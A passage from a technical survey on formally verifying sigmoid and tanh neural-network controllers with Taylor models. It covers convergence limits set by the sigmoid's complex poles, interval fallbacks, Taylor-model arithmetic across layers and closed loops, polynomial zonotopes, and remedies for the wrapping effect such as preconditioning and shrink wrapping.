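| 3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

Raising the order by two multiplies the bound by about (w/π)². At w = 1 the bound shrinks tenfold with each such increase, and order 12 brings it below one millionth. At w = 3 it shrinks by only 9 percent, and getting below one millionth takes order 290. At w = 4 it grows by 62 percent with each increase.

For odd n, the nth derivative is largest in absolute value at zero, which is also the midpoint here, so each entry equals the absolute value of the first omitted nonzero term of the Taylor series at the edge of the interval. The coefficients shrink quickly, from 0.25 for x to 0.0000214 for x⁹, but at x = 4 the powers of x grow faster than the coefficients shrink.

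Xie and Alanwar calculated the actual error on [−4, 4], where the sigmoid stays between 0.018 and 0.982. The largest error is 0.82 at order 4, 2.1 at order 8 and 3.46 at order 10. At order 32 it is about 700, and at order 64 about 1.6 million.

### The cap on certifiable width

The growth of the error has a short explanation when the midpoint is zero. The sigmoid is 1/2 plus a sum with one term for each pair of poles. With t = x/π, the term for the nearest pair is

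2x/(x² + π²) = (2/π)·(t − t³ + t⁵ − …).

This is a geometric series, so there is an exact formula for the error of cutting it off. If tᵏ is the last power kept, the error has absolute value

(2/π)·tᵏ⁺²/(1 + t²).

The formula holds for every real t, including where the infinite series diverges. If t > 1, the error grows without limit as k increases. At t = 1, it stays at 1/π ≈ 0.32, and the more distant poles add to it because their errors have the same sign. So no order can bring the largest error below 1/π on an interval centred at zero with a half-width of π or more.

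Xie and Alanwar proved a general version of this result for functions whose nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles, placed symmetrically above and below the real line. For a sigmoid expanded around m, write ζ = iπ for the upper pole and u = (x − m)/(ζ − m), so that |u| = |x − m|/d. At order N, the pair of poles contributes exactly

2·Re[ uᴺ⁺¹ / ((m − ζ)(1 − u)) ]

to the error, where Re means the real part. The size of the complex number in brackets grows like (w/d)ᴺ⁺¹ at the edge of the interval. Its real part could still be zero there, because the direction of the number changes with x.

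To deal with this, the proof considers the last 1/N of the distance from the midpoint to the edge. On this stretch the size of the number remains within a constant factor of its largest value. Its direction meanwhile turns through an angle of at least a constant divided by N, so it cannot stay perpendicular to the real axis. Somewhere on the stretch, the error is therefore at least

(c/N)·(w/d)ᴺ⁺¹

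for some constant c > 0, once N is large enough for the more distant poles not to matter.

A sound remainder can never be smaller than the true error. If tol is the largest remainder that the verifier will accept, w must satisfy

w ≤ d·(N·tol/c)^(1/(N+1)).

For large N, the right-hand side is close to d·tol^(1/N), which caps the certifiable half-width. This cap rises towards d as the order increases but never exceeds it. A tighter bound on the remainder cannot help with a half-width beyond d, because the limit comes from the polynomial's own error.

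Xie and Alanwar compared the cap with the largest half-width they could certify for intervals centred at zero, using a tolerance of one millionth.

| Order N | Cap π·tol^(1/N) | Measured limit | Measured limit divided by cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| 16 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| 32 | 2.04 | 2.08 | 1.02 |
| 48 | 2.36 | 2.37 | 1.007 |

The measured limits approach the cap from above, so the formula is only a rough guide at low orders. Most of the gap at order 4 comes from constants the formula leaves out. Solving (2/π)·(w/π)ᴺ⁺¹ = tol for w gives values within about 1 percent of all five measurements. Raising the order also brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from order 4 to 16 adds 1.2 to the half-width, but going from 32 to 48 adds only 0.3.

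Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, and the rescaling halves both the half-width and the tolerance for the underlying sigmoid, so the limit for tanh is slightly less than half the limit for the sigmoid. The predicted ratio is 2^(−1−1/N), or 0.489 at order 32, which matches the measurement.

### Sharper gates and the switching point

Some controllers use a sigmoid as a gate that blends two control laws, such as weak damping on one side of a threshold and strong damping on the other. The gate is σ(x/τ), where the temperature τ sets how gradual the change is. A small τ makes the gate almost a step. Dividing x by τ moves the nearest poles to ±iπτ, so

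d = √(m² + π²τ²).

At m = 0, the radius shrinks in proportion to τ, from 3.14 at τ = 1 to 0.79 at τ = 0.25.

Large weights have the same effect in an ordinary network. The neuron σ(8x) is a gate with τ = 1/8. Its radius of convergence is still π in the pre-activation 8x, but only about 0.39 in the input x. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter et al., 2021) left the effect of weight magnitude on verification to future work. The poles partly explain this effect, since larger weights shrink the input range on which a Taylor polynomial of any order can be accurate.

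At a fixed temperature, d is smallest at m = 0, where the gate switches from one law to the other. At order 16 and τ = 1, Xie and Alanwar measured a limit of 1.42 at m = 0 and about 4.7 at m = 12. This is inconvenient for verification, because a proof matters most where the controller switches laws.

*Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) found the same pattern numerically by computing the sigmoid's radius of convergence from its derivatives at many points. The radius grew almost linearly far from the origin, and at the origin it shrank towards zero as the slope increased. The paper attributed the linear growth to the flatness of the curve, but the distance to the poles explains both trends.

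In a closed loop with a sharp gate, accumulated error can limit verification as well as the poles. Xie and Alanwar predicted that at high orders, sharper gates would increase the advantage of Chebyshev polynomials, which the poles do not cap in the same way. But the advantage did not grow as predicted, and the largest initial set they could verify shrank roughly as τ^0.7 with both Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials. By then the limit came from the boxes that carried the accumulated error from step to step.

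### When a high enough order is enough

In their 2020 article, Ivanov and colleagues wrote that a sufficiently high order achieves the desired approximation error. *Verisig 2.0* makes the broader claim that Taylor models can approximate any differentiable function over a bounded range, given a high enough order. Karl Weierstrass proved that some polynomial comes as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed interval. But both papers require the polynomial in a Taylor model to match the function's derivatives at the centre of the domain, so it must be the Taylor polynomial, which may diverge as the order increases.

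For a sigmoid, the 2020 statement is correct whenever the half-width is below π, wherever the midpoint lies. The uniform bound then tends to zero as the order increases. In the article's worked example, the half-width is 0.0914, and each extra order shrinks the uniform bound by a factor of about 34.

If the interval contains zero, π is also the exact limit on the half-width w for the article's method, even where the Taylor series converges further out. The method multiplies a power of w by the derivative's largest absolute value on the interval, which every odd derivative reaches at zero. On [−1, 9] the half-width is 5, so the bound grows by a factor of about 1.6 per order even though the polynomials slowly converge. Cauchy's estimate at the midpoint avoids this problem because it needs only a disc with a radius between w and d. For tanh, the corresponding limit on the half-width is π/2.

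*AMITE* (Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj, 2020) reports this failure in tanh networks with three to seven layers. Conventional Taylor models diverged for inputs greater than π/2, and sometimes for smaller inputs because errors built up between layers. The paper's tanh series is centred at zero, so it diverges even on a narrow interval around 3. This makes it more fragile than a series centred on each neuron's own interval.

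The same paper explains the divergence without using poles. It starts from the formula

tanh(v) = ∫ sin(ξv)/sinh(πξ/2) dξ, integrated over ξ from 0 to ∞.

Expanding the sine in powers of ξv and integrating term by term gives the Taylor series of tanh. A truncated sine series is very inaccurate at high frequencies ξ. When |v| is at least π/2, the factor 1/sinh(πξ/2) does not decay fast enough to offset this error.

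Sanchirico and colleagues therefore stop the integral at a frequency where the truncated sine is still accurate. The coefficients then depend on the order and the width of the range, and the polynomial no longer matches the derivatives of tanh at zero. With about 25 terms, it follows tanh over [−20, 20]. The error bounds come from a numerical search that starts on a coarse grid, so their reliability depends on that search.

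In a closed loop, a higher order may not help. Xie and Alanwar tested orders 4 and 8 on TORA, a standard benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. With both orders, they proved the required property for the published set of starting states. They then enlarged this set until the proofs failed. With a sigmoid controller, the proofs for both orders failed at 82 times the published half-width. With a tanh controller, the proofs last succeeded at 116 times the published half-width for order 4 and 109 times for order 8.

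### The exact-range fallback

When the input interval is too wide for a Taylor polynomial, a verifier can use only the neuron's output range instead. Since σ is increasing, the output range for pre-activations in [l, u] is exactly [σ(l), σ(u)]. This range is never wider than 1, whereas the remainder of a Taylor polynomial can grow without limit.

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) encloses a whole layer in this way. For each neuron, two linear programs find the smallest and largest pre-activation, and applying the activation function to these two values gives the ends of the output range. Together, the ranges form a box. The method works for any activation that never decreases, including ReLU and tanh.

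The range of each neuron is exact if the bounds on its pre-activation are, but the box does not record how the neurons vary together. Suppose that one neuron computes σ(z), another computes σ(−z), and the next layer adds them. The sum is always 1. The fallback treats the two outputs as independent and gives these enclosures:

- For z in [−1, 1], each output lies in [0.27, 0.73], so the sum lies in [0.54, 1.46].
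- For z in [−4, 4], each output lies in [0.018, 0.982], so the sum lies in [0.04, 1.96].

Taylor models keep z as a shared variable. At order 4 the two polynomials are 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 and 1/2 − z/4 + z³/48, which add up to exactly 1, leaving only the remainders. On [−1, 1] the sum is 1 ± 0.0042, about a hundred times tighter than the fallback. On [−4, 4] each remainder is at least ±0.82, so the bound on the sum is no tighter than 1 ± 1.6. With the tightest possible remainders, the two methods give equally tight bounds when the range has a half-width of √12 ≈ 3.46.

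*Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) applies the interval calculation layer by layer and defines excess width as the width of the computed interval minus the width of the true range. In the example above, the true range of the sum is a single point, so the computed interval's whole width is excess. When a layer's computed interval is too wide, later layers start from that wider interval.

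The lost information matters even more in a closed loop. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes enclosures of a function from enclosures of its range. A Taylor model encloses the function, so it records which command goes with which state of the plant. A range only lists the possible commands, so the verifier must combine every command with every state, including pairs that never occur. A Taylor model with a very large remainder has much the same problem, because nearly all of its width comes from an interval that doesn't depend on the state.

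Tests on handwritten digits show how much the loss can matter. Xie and Alanwar tried to prove that a tanh network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons keeps the same prediction when the contrast of an image changes by up to 30 percent. They succeeded for 52 of 60 digits with order-4 Taylor polynomials and for none with interval arithmetic, which uses the exact range of every neuron.

The fallback can also hide the failure of a Taylor polynomial. Xie and Alanwar retracted a pilot result after finding that their program had silently replaced diverged Taylor layers with exact ranges. They then switched the fallback off and tested random layers of 16 tanh neurons. The Taylor enclosures were 1.02 times as wide as Chebyshev ones at a pre-activation half-width of 0.5, 3.1 times as wide at 2, just beyond the Taylor series' convergence radius of π/2, and 45.7 times as wide at 6. A verifier can preserve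 the links between neurons on such wide ranges by splitting the input set into smaller pieces or by using a different kind of polynomial.

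## Carrying polynomials and error intervals through a network

Taylor's theorem gives an enclosure for a single sigmoid, but each layer of a network combines the previous layer's outputs before applying its own sigmoids. A verifier therefore needs rules for adding, multiplying and composing enclosures, and each rule must produce an enclosure that contains the true value.

### Taylor models and their arithmetic

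A Taylor model of a function f over a box D is a polynomial p together with a remainder interval I such that f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in D. All the Taylor models in a calculation share the same variables x. For a network that controls a plant, these are usually the plant's initial state variables.

Soundness does not require the derivative-matching condition in Ivanov and colleagues' definition, and *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) allows any polynomial. The 2020 algorithm itself generally violates the condition in the first layer, because it expands each sigmoid around the midpoint of the pre-activation's interval, which may differ from the pre-activation's value at the centre of D.

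Addition works separately on the two parts:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂).

Multiplying by a number scales both the polynomial and the remainder. The pre-activation of a neuron with weights W₁, …, W_N and bias b therefore has the polynomial W₁p₁ + … + W_N p_N + b and the remainder W₁I₁ + … + W_N I_N. If the incoming remainders are ±r₁, …, ±r_N, the new remainder is ±(|W₁|r₁ + … + |W_N|r_N). The formula uses absolute values because an interval contains no information about where an error came from, so the verifier must assume that the weighted errors all have the same sign.

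Products take more work. If the true values are p₁ + e₁ and p₂ + e₂, their product is

p₁p₂ + p₁e₂ + p₂e₁ + e₁e₂.

The first term is a polynomial, but its degree is the sum of the two degrees, and repeated products would soon make it unmanageable. The verifier fixes an order k, removes the terms of degree above k, and adds an interval containing their values to the remainder. Write r for the removed terms and B(p) for an interval containing the range of p over D. The product rule is then

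(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂ − r, B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂ + B(r)).

Suppose f lies in x ± 0.01 and g in 1 + x² ± 0.02 for x in [−0.5, 0.5], and the order is 2. The product of the polynomials is x + x³, so the verifier keeps x and moves x³, which lies in ±0.125, into the remainder. The errors from f and g add 0.5 × 0.02 + 1.25 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0227. The product fg therefore lies in x ± 0.1477, and most of the remainder comes from the x³ term. At order 3 the verifier would keep x³, and the remainder would be ±0.0227.

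Removing a term of any degree is sound as long as its range is added to the remainder. Ariadne, a tool for analysing hybrid systems, discards terms with small coefficients this way, a step that *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) calls sweeping. According to the paper, a good sweeping scheme is crucial to efficiency, and the arithmetic must handle floating-point rounding errors correctly.

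Tools usually rescale the variables so that D becomes [−1, 1] in every dimension (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026, *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*). A product of powers of the rescaled variables never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so each removed term is bounded by the absolute value of its coefficient.

The verifier composes functions using only the rules for sums and products. If the polynomial a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² approximates the outer function, the verifier applies it to a Taylor model of z by evaluating a₀ + z·(a₁ + a₂z) from the inside out. It then adds the outer function's remainder. That remainder is valid only on the interval for which the verifier computed it, so this interval must contain every value z can take, with z's remainder included.

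### What shared variables preserve

*A library of Taylor models for PVS automatic proof checker* points out that interval arithmetic encloses x − x in [−1, 1] when x is in [0, 1]. A Taylor model represents x as the polynomial x with zero remainder, so subtracting it from itself gives exactly zero.

When a verifier subtracts a sigmoid from itself, Taylor models cancel nearly all of the error that interval arithmetic leaves. For x in [0, 0.2], σ(x) lies in [0.5, 0.5498], so interval arithmetic bounds σ(x) − σ(x) by about ±0.05. The sigmoid's order-2 Taylor model has a remainder of about ±0.125 × 0.1³/6 = ±2.1 × 10⁻⁵. When the verifier subtracts this model from itself, the polynomials cancel and the remainders add up to about ±4 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than a thousand times tighter than the interval bound. The result is not exactly zero because the verifier treats the two remainders as unrelated,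 even though they describe the same error.

Likewise, when a layer combines different neurons that share inputs, only the remainder in each neuron's output behaves like an interval.

### The layer algorithm

The algorithm of Ivanov and colleagues starts with a Taylor model for each of the network's inputs. In a closed loop, the analysis of the plant supplies these. For each layer, the algorithm then does the following:

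1. It applies the weights and biases to the incoming Taylor models, which gives a Taylor model of each pre-activation.
2. It bounds each pre-activation with interval arithmetic, including its remainder.
3. It encloses the sigmoid over that interval with a Taylor polynomial and remainder, as for a single neuron.
4. It substitutes the pre-activation's Taylor model into the sigmoid's polynomial and adds the sigmoid's remainder.

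The resulting Taylor models, still in the original variables, become the inputs to the next layer. A final layer without an activation needs only step 1.

Induction over the layers proves that the result contains every true output. The claim is that for every x in D and every sensor error within its stated bound, each neuron's true output differs from its polynomial at x by a number in its remainder. This holds for the network's inputs because the algorithm starts from valid enclosures of them.

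Now assume the claim for one layer and fix x and the sensor errors. The true output of each neuron j is pⱼ(x) + eⱼ for some eⱼ in Iⱼ. A pre-activation z in the next layer is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a bias, so

z = (W₁p₁(x) + … + W_N p_N(x) + b) + (W₁e₁ + … + W_N e_N).

The first bracket is the new polynomial at x, and the second lies in the new remainder, so z lies in the interval from step 2. Taylor's theorem therefore applies at z, and σ(z) equals the sigmoid's polynomial at z plus a number in the sigmoid's remainder. The rules for sums and products enclose the polynomial's value at z, and adding the sigmoid's remainder encloses σ(z). This proves the claim for the next layer, and repeating the argument layer by layer proves it for the output.

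The argument holds however loose the intervals are, but if one remainder anywhere in the network is invalid, the argument no longer guarantees the bounds for any later layer.

### The second-order formula for one neuron

For a single neuron at order 2, the result of step 4 fits into one formula. Let the pre-activation be z = p + e, where p is its polynomial and e lies in its remainder I. Expand the sigmoid around a, and write s₀, s₁ and s₂ for σ(a), σ′(a) and σ″(a), and J for the sigmoid's own remainder. Substituting p + e into the expansion gives

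σ(z) ∈ s₀ + s₁(p − a + e) + ½s₂(p − a + e)² + J.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain e gives the polynomial

s₀ + s₁(p − a) + ½s₂(p − a)²

and the remainder

(s₁ + s₂·B(p − a))·I + ½s₂·I² + J.

If p has degree above 1, the square also produces terms above order 2. The verifier can keep them or move them into the remainder.

*Verisig 2.0* multiplies everything out into powers of p. The printed polynomial has s₂p² where the derivation gives ½s₂p², and the remainder is missing the same factor of ½. The expansion just before it in the paper includes the ½, so this looks like a misprint and isn't evidence of an error in the tool. However, a verifier that implemented the printed version would be unsound. In the single-neuron example, the printed polynomial is too low by up to 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, which the printed remainder of about ±5.5 × 10⁻⁴ does not cover.

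Keeping p − a together also gives a slightly tighter remainder than multiplying out. Multiplying out puts p and a in separate terms, and interval arithmetic bounds them as if they could take their worst values independently.

### Inherited error and truncation error

In the formula, J comes from cutting off the sigmoid's series at this neuron. The terms containing I come from errors already in the pre-activation, which the sigmoid multiplies by roughly its slope.

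In the example from Ivanov and colleagues, the sensor reading y has a measurement error of ±0.01 and the neuron computes σ(0.2y + 0.1). The weight scales the measurement error to ±0.002 in the pre-activation. The sigmoid's slope is close to 1/4, so the inherited error in the output is about ±5.0 × 10⁻⁴. The truncation error J is about ±1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 3 percent of the total. A third-order expansion would reduce J to less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ but leave the total almost unchanged.

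A valid remainder cannot be smaller than 4.99 × 10⁻⁴, because for a fixed state of the plant, the sensor error alone can move the neuron's output that far in either direction. This enclosure is therefore close to the tightest possible. If the ±0.01 came from an earlier approximation instead of from the sensor, the arithmetic would be the same, but the verifier could reduce the ±0.01 by improving that approximation.

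There is another truncation to account for if the verifier limits the result to order 2 in the plant's state. Rescale the two state variables as x₁ = 0.05 + 0.05u and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.3v, with u and v in [−1, 1]. The pre-activation's polynomial is then

0.1342 + 0.0112u + 0.0708v + 0.001u² − 0.0012uv + 0.054v².

Squaring it produces terms of degree 3 and 4. Moving these into the remainder adds an interval from −1.37 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, which is several times larger than J. The neuron's Taylor model is

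σ(0.2y + 0.1) ∈ 0.53350 + 0.00279u + 0.01763v + 0.00025u² − 0.00032uv + 0.01339v² + [−6.5 × 10⁻⁴, 6.2 × 10⁻⁴].

Raising the order to 4 throughout would reduce the remainder by less than a fifth, to about ±5.2 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of that reduction would come from keeping the higher powers of the state rather than from approximating the sigmoid better.

The second-order model is already enough to prove that the output stays below the safety limit of 0.568. Interval arithmetic could not prove this because its upper bound was 0.5688. The polynomial above increases with u and curves upwards in v, so its largest value is at a corner of the domain, in this case u = v = 1, where it equals 0.56724. Adding the remainder gives an upper bound of 0.56786, which is below the limit.

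In the last step, bounding the polynomial term by term would give an upper bound of 0.5679 before adding the remainder and 0.5685 after, and the verifier would again return "unknown". This method counts the term −0.00032uv as positive, although it is negative at the corner where the other terms are largest. A crude range calculation can therefore lose information in the Taylor model that would have been enough for a proof.

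Inherited error can also change which sigmoid polynomial is the better choice. Huang and colleagues compare two enclosures of the sigmoid:

- 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with remainder [−7.93 × 10⁻⁵, 1.92 × 10⁻⁴];
- 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with remainder ±2.42 × 10⁻⁴.

The POLAR paper substitutes the Taylor model 0.1y − 0.1y² ± 0.1 for x, with y in [−1, 1], and the enclosure that had the smaller remainder ends up with the larger one. The paper reports a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477] for this enclosure and ±0.0253 for the other. Applying the product rule directly gives at most ±0.0257 for the first, so the difference is about 2 percent, not nearly a factor of two. The paper's point still holds, because the first enclosure's slope of 0.25 passes on slightly more of the large incoming error than the other's slope of 0.24855. The POLAR tool therefore compares two kinds of polynomial after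 the substitution and keeps the one with the smaller remainder.

### Joining the network to the plant

After the network's last layer, the command and the plant's current state are both Taylor models in the plant's initial state variables, so the analysis preserves how the command depends on the state.

In a one-variable example, each step adds the command to the state, x⁺ = x + u, and the controller computes u = 1/2 − σ(2x). If the state starts in [−0.2, 0.2], the commands lie in ±0.0987, and adding the two intervals gives a range of ±0.2987 for the next state. The second-order Taylor model of the command is −x/2 ± 0.0013, so the next state is x/2 ± 0.0013, which lies in ±0.1013. The controller roughly halves the state's distance from zero, but the interval calculation allows the state to move farther away.

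Most plants move continuously between commands, following a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u). The verifier treats the command as an extra state variable with derivative zero and must enclose the solution over one control period. The solution satisfies

x(t) = x₀ + ∫ f(x(s), u) ds, integrated over s from 0 to t,

where x₀ is the state at the start of the period. Picard iteration makes a guess for x(t), inserts it on the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess.

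Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, work through the equation dx/dt = 1 + x² with x₀ in [0, 0.5]. Starting from the constant guess x₀ and keeping terms up to order 4, the iteration gives

x₀ + t + x₀²t

and then

x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3.

Another round changes nothing at this order, so the polynomial is finished. It depends on both the starting state and the time.

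The remainder needs a different argument, because a verifier normally has no formula for the true solution. Chen and colleagues guess a remainder of [−1, 1] and apply the same integral to the polynomial plus this interval, for times up to 0.2. The result is the same polynomial with the remainder [−0.6, 0.82], which lies inside the guess. The integral therefore maps every continuous function in the guessed enclosure to a function in that enclosure. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, it maps some function in the enclosure to itself, and that function solves the equation. Since the equation has only one solution for each starting state, the enclosure contains it. If the new remainder had not fit inside the guess, the verifier would have tried a larger interval, and it could also have shortened the time step.

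Once the check succeeds, the verifier can apply the integral again to tighten the remainder. With a tight bound on the polynomial's range, the remainder in this example shrinks to about [0, 0.031]. The exact solution is x(t) = tan(t + arctan x₀), which differs from the polynomial by at most 0.0093, so the final remainder is valid but more than three times as large as necessary.

Verifiers usually divide a control period into several shorter time steps, each with its own Taylor model. Setting t to the end of the last step gives the state at the next sensor reading, and substituting the earlier Taylor models expresses that state in terms of the original starting state. The sensor equation then gives the network's new inputs, and the cycle repeats.

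The induction over layers extends to this loop, with the plant's enclosure as one more step in each cycle. Huang and colleagues proved the resulting theorem for POLAR, and Wang and colleagues state it for POLAR's successor. Inserting any starting state from the initial set into the Taylor model for a given time step produces a small box that contains the state the system reaches from there at each moment of that step. This is stronger than the computed set containing the reachable set, because it holds for each starting state separately.

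The same arithmetic works for controllers that are not neural networks. Le and colleagues analyse controllers that choose each command by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function. They treat each gradient step as a transition of the system, much like a layer of a network, and alternate between the controller's steps and the plant's. They had to develop extra techniques to limit the growth of the remainder, because the gradients contain products and quotients of many trigonometric terms and each operation adds to it.

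### Polynomial zonotopes

Some tools store sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can hold the same information as Taylor models in a different form. An ordinary zonotope consists of the points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, where c is the centre, each gⱼ is a fixed vector called a generator, and each βⱼ ranges over [−1, 1]. A polynomial zonotope adds more generators, each multiplied by a product of powers of other variables α₁, …, α_p, which also range over [−1, 1]. The α are called dependent factors because the same one can appear in many terms, and the β are called independent factors because each appears in only one.

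The neuron's Taylor model from the example translates directly. The variables u and v become α₁ and α₂, and the six coefficients of the polynomial become the centre and five generators. The remainder runs from −6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, so its midpoint moves into the centre and its half-width, about 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, becomes the generator of one independent factor:

0.53348 + 0.00279α₁ + 0.01763α₂ + 0.00025α₁² − 0.00032α₁α₂ + 0.01339α₂² + 0.00064β₁.

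*Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) proves that this kind of conversion is exact for the set that any Taylor model defines. *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (2020) extends the format by allowing constraints on the factors, and shows that the extended format includes Taylor models, zonotopes and intervals as special cases. It converts a polynomial zonotope by relabeling each independent factor as an additional dependent one.

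Two representations can describe the same set without describing the same function. Wang and colleagues classify polynomial zonotopes as range enclosures because their factors are not the initial state variables. In the conversion above, however, the factors are those variables, since α₁ and α₂ are u and v renamed. The link to the initial state remains as long as the tool keeps each factor tied to the same variable. If the tool later replaces several factors with new ones to save space, the set may still be valid, but the record of which command belongs to which state is lost.

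The zonotope form has the advantage that errors from earlier steps can cancel. Suppose a neuron's output has an error of ±r, and the next two linear steps copy the output and subtract one copy from the other. Taylor-model arithmetic gives each copy its own remainder, so the result has an error of ±2r. A polynomial zonotope writes the error as rβ with the same β in both copies, so the subtraction gives exactly zero. Symbolic remainders let Taylor models track shared errors in the same way.

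## How the error grows across layers and time, and how it is contained

The truncation error of a sigmoid depends on the half-width w of its pre-activation interval, and that interval includes the remainder from earlier layers. A larger remainder widens the next interval and increases its truncation error. At order 2 this error grows with the cube of w, so the enclosure can stay tight for many steps and then widen sharply within a few.

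### Runaway growth

A simplified model shows when this happens. Suppose every pre-activation interval is centred on zero and its polynomial part always covers ±w₀. If the inherited error is ±e, the half-width is w = w₀ + e. A second-order sigmoid passes on e/4 and adds up to w³/48. Whatever comes next, either another layer's weights or the plant and its sensors, multiplies the total by some gain G before it reaches the next sigmoid. The new inherited error is

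G·(e/4 + w³/48).

With G = 4, old errors stay the same size, and each pass adds w³/12 to the half-width. Starting from w₀ = 1, the half-width grows to 1.08, 1.19, 1.33, 1.53, 1.82, 2.32, 3.37 and 6.56, and reaches about 30 on the ninth pass. Starting from w₀ = 0.5, it takes 28 passes to get that far. With G = 2, each pass halves the old error, and for w₀ = 1 the half-width settles at about 1.12. But if w₀ is above 4/3, the half-width grows without limit, even though each pass still halves the old error.

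Xie and Alanwar measured a similar threshold on TORA, a benchmark with a cart on a spring. They used a sigmoid controller and order-4 Taylor polynomials. When the starting set was 40 times the published half-width, the enclosure lasted more than 640 control steps. At 52 times the half-width, it lasted only 32 steps, and doubling the polynomial order added just one more step. At 82 times the half-width, the Taylor enclosure was at most 10 percent wider than a Chebyshev enclosure for the first five steps, but 3.6 times as wide by step nine. At step ten, its width reached 196 and the run failed.

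The remainder can also grow because Taylor-model arithmetic does not account for errors that cancel. In the one-variable loop with x⁺ = x + u and u = 1/2 − σ(2x), an error e in the state changes the command by about −e/2, so the true error shrinks to about e/2 at each step. The verifier instead adds the sizes of the state and command errors, as if they were unrelated, and gets 1.5e. With order-2 Taylor models and an initial state in [−0.2, 0.2], the polynomial part halves at each step while the remainder grows by at least 50%. After ten steps the true state is within ±0.0002 of zero, but the enclosure is ±0.056 and still growing.

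### The wrapping effect

In several dimensions, the shape of the remainder causes further growth. If a square with corners at (±1, ±1) is rotated by 45 degrees, its corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2 from the centre, so the smallest axis-aligned box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Rotating this box by 45 degrees and putting a new box around it increases the width by the same factor again. After eight such steps, the original square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. This growth from repeatedly boxing a rotated or bent set is called the wrapping effect.

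Smaller rotations don't help. A rotation by θ widens the box by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|. A full turn in one-degree steps makes the box about 480 times as wide, and as the steps shrink, the factor approaches e^(2π) ≈ 535.

Rotations of this kind are common in closed loops. A pendulum's state circles in the plane of position and velocity, and each layer's weight matrix mixes the outputs of the previous layer. The polynomial part of a Taylor model follows such motions without enclosing them in a box. But the remainder is a box, so Taylor models still suffer from wrapping, as Wang and colleagues point out.

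### Preconditioning

One remedy is to rotate the box with the set. We can write the rotating square as Qy, where y ranges over a fixed box and the matrix Q holds the directions of the square's sides. Each rotation changes only Q, so the enclosure does not grow.

After a general linear map, the sides of the box may no longer be perpendicular. A QR factorisation writes the resulting matrix as a product QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that define the new frame, and the upper triangular matrix R contains the remaining stretching and shearing.

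In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov and colleagues adapted this technique, called preconditioning, from the analysis of differential equations to neural networks. For each layer, their algorithm does the following:

1. It writes the vector of pre-activations as c + Mx + N(x) + I, where c is constant, Mx contains the linear terms, N(x) the higher-order terms, and I the remainder. The variables x are scaled to [−1, 1].
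2. It factors M as QR and splits the model into an inner part, y = Rx + QᵀN(x) + QᵀI, and an outer part, Qy + c. Here Qᵀ is the transpose of Q, which undoes its rotation.
3. It expands the layer's sigmoids using the outer part, which has no remainder.
4. It substitutes the inner part, which gives ordinary Taylor models for the next layer.

In step 4's substitution, the printed algorithm has I where the split has QᵀI. This is probably a misprint, because rotating I by Q may produce a set that does not contain the original remainder.

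The method needs a matrix factorisation for every layer at every control step, and the remainder must also cover the rounding errors in Q. The method chooses Q using only the linear terms. This is usually reasonable after scaling, since powers of the variables never exceed 1, but a strongly curved set may have no good frame. Changing frames can also enlarge a remainder that was already an axis-aligned box. In two dimensions, enclosing a square box of half-width r in a frame turned by 45 degrees takes a box of half-width √2·r. Enclosing that box in the original frame takes a half-width of 2r, which is double the original error.

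The tool also rejoins the inner and outer parts after every layer instead of keeping a chain of them. Ivanov and colleagues explain that in such a chain, most of the variation would be in the innermost part, and preconditioning would be less effective for the later layers.

### Shrink wrapping

Preconditioning slows the growth of a Taylor model's remainder but cannot remove it. Shrink wrapping removes the remainder by replacing the Taylor model with a slightly larger set that needs none. The old error becomes part of the polynomial, so later steps can track it.

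In the one-variable loop, the first step gives a state of 0.1u ± 0.0013, with u in [−1, 1]. Shrink wrapping rewrites this as 0.1013v, where v is a new variable in [−1, 1]. The set of possible states is the same, but the next step now halves all of it, including the part that used to be the remainder.

*Verisig 2.0* applies shrink wrapping when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 percent of the Taylor model's total range. Under this rule, the loop wraps after steps 1, 3 and 8. After ten steps the enclosure is about ±0.0002, almost the same as the true range. Without shrink wrapping, it would be ±0.056.

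In one dimension, wrapping keeps the range of possible states and loses only the record of which starting state leads to each one. With more variables, it can also lose the links between them. Suppose two state variables both equal 0.1u ± 0.0013, so they never differ by more than 0.0026. Wrapping each one separately gives 0.1013v₁ and 0.1013v₂, which can differ by 0.2026, so the set of possible states grows from a thin diagonal strip to a full square. If safety depends on the difference between the two variables, such as the gap between two cars, a single wrap at the wrong moment can make the proof fail.

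A more careful version multiplies the Taylor models by the inverse of M, so that the linear part becomes the identity, and then enlarges the set just enough to cover the remainder. This preserves slanted shapes, but it requires M to have an inverse, and in the example of the two equal variables M has no inverse. Ivanov and colleagues chose the simple box version because it lost no precision in their initial experiments. They warn that applying it too often throws away useful information, so they set a threshold.

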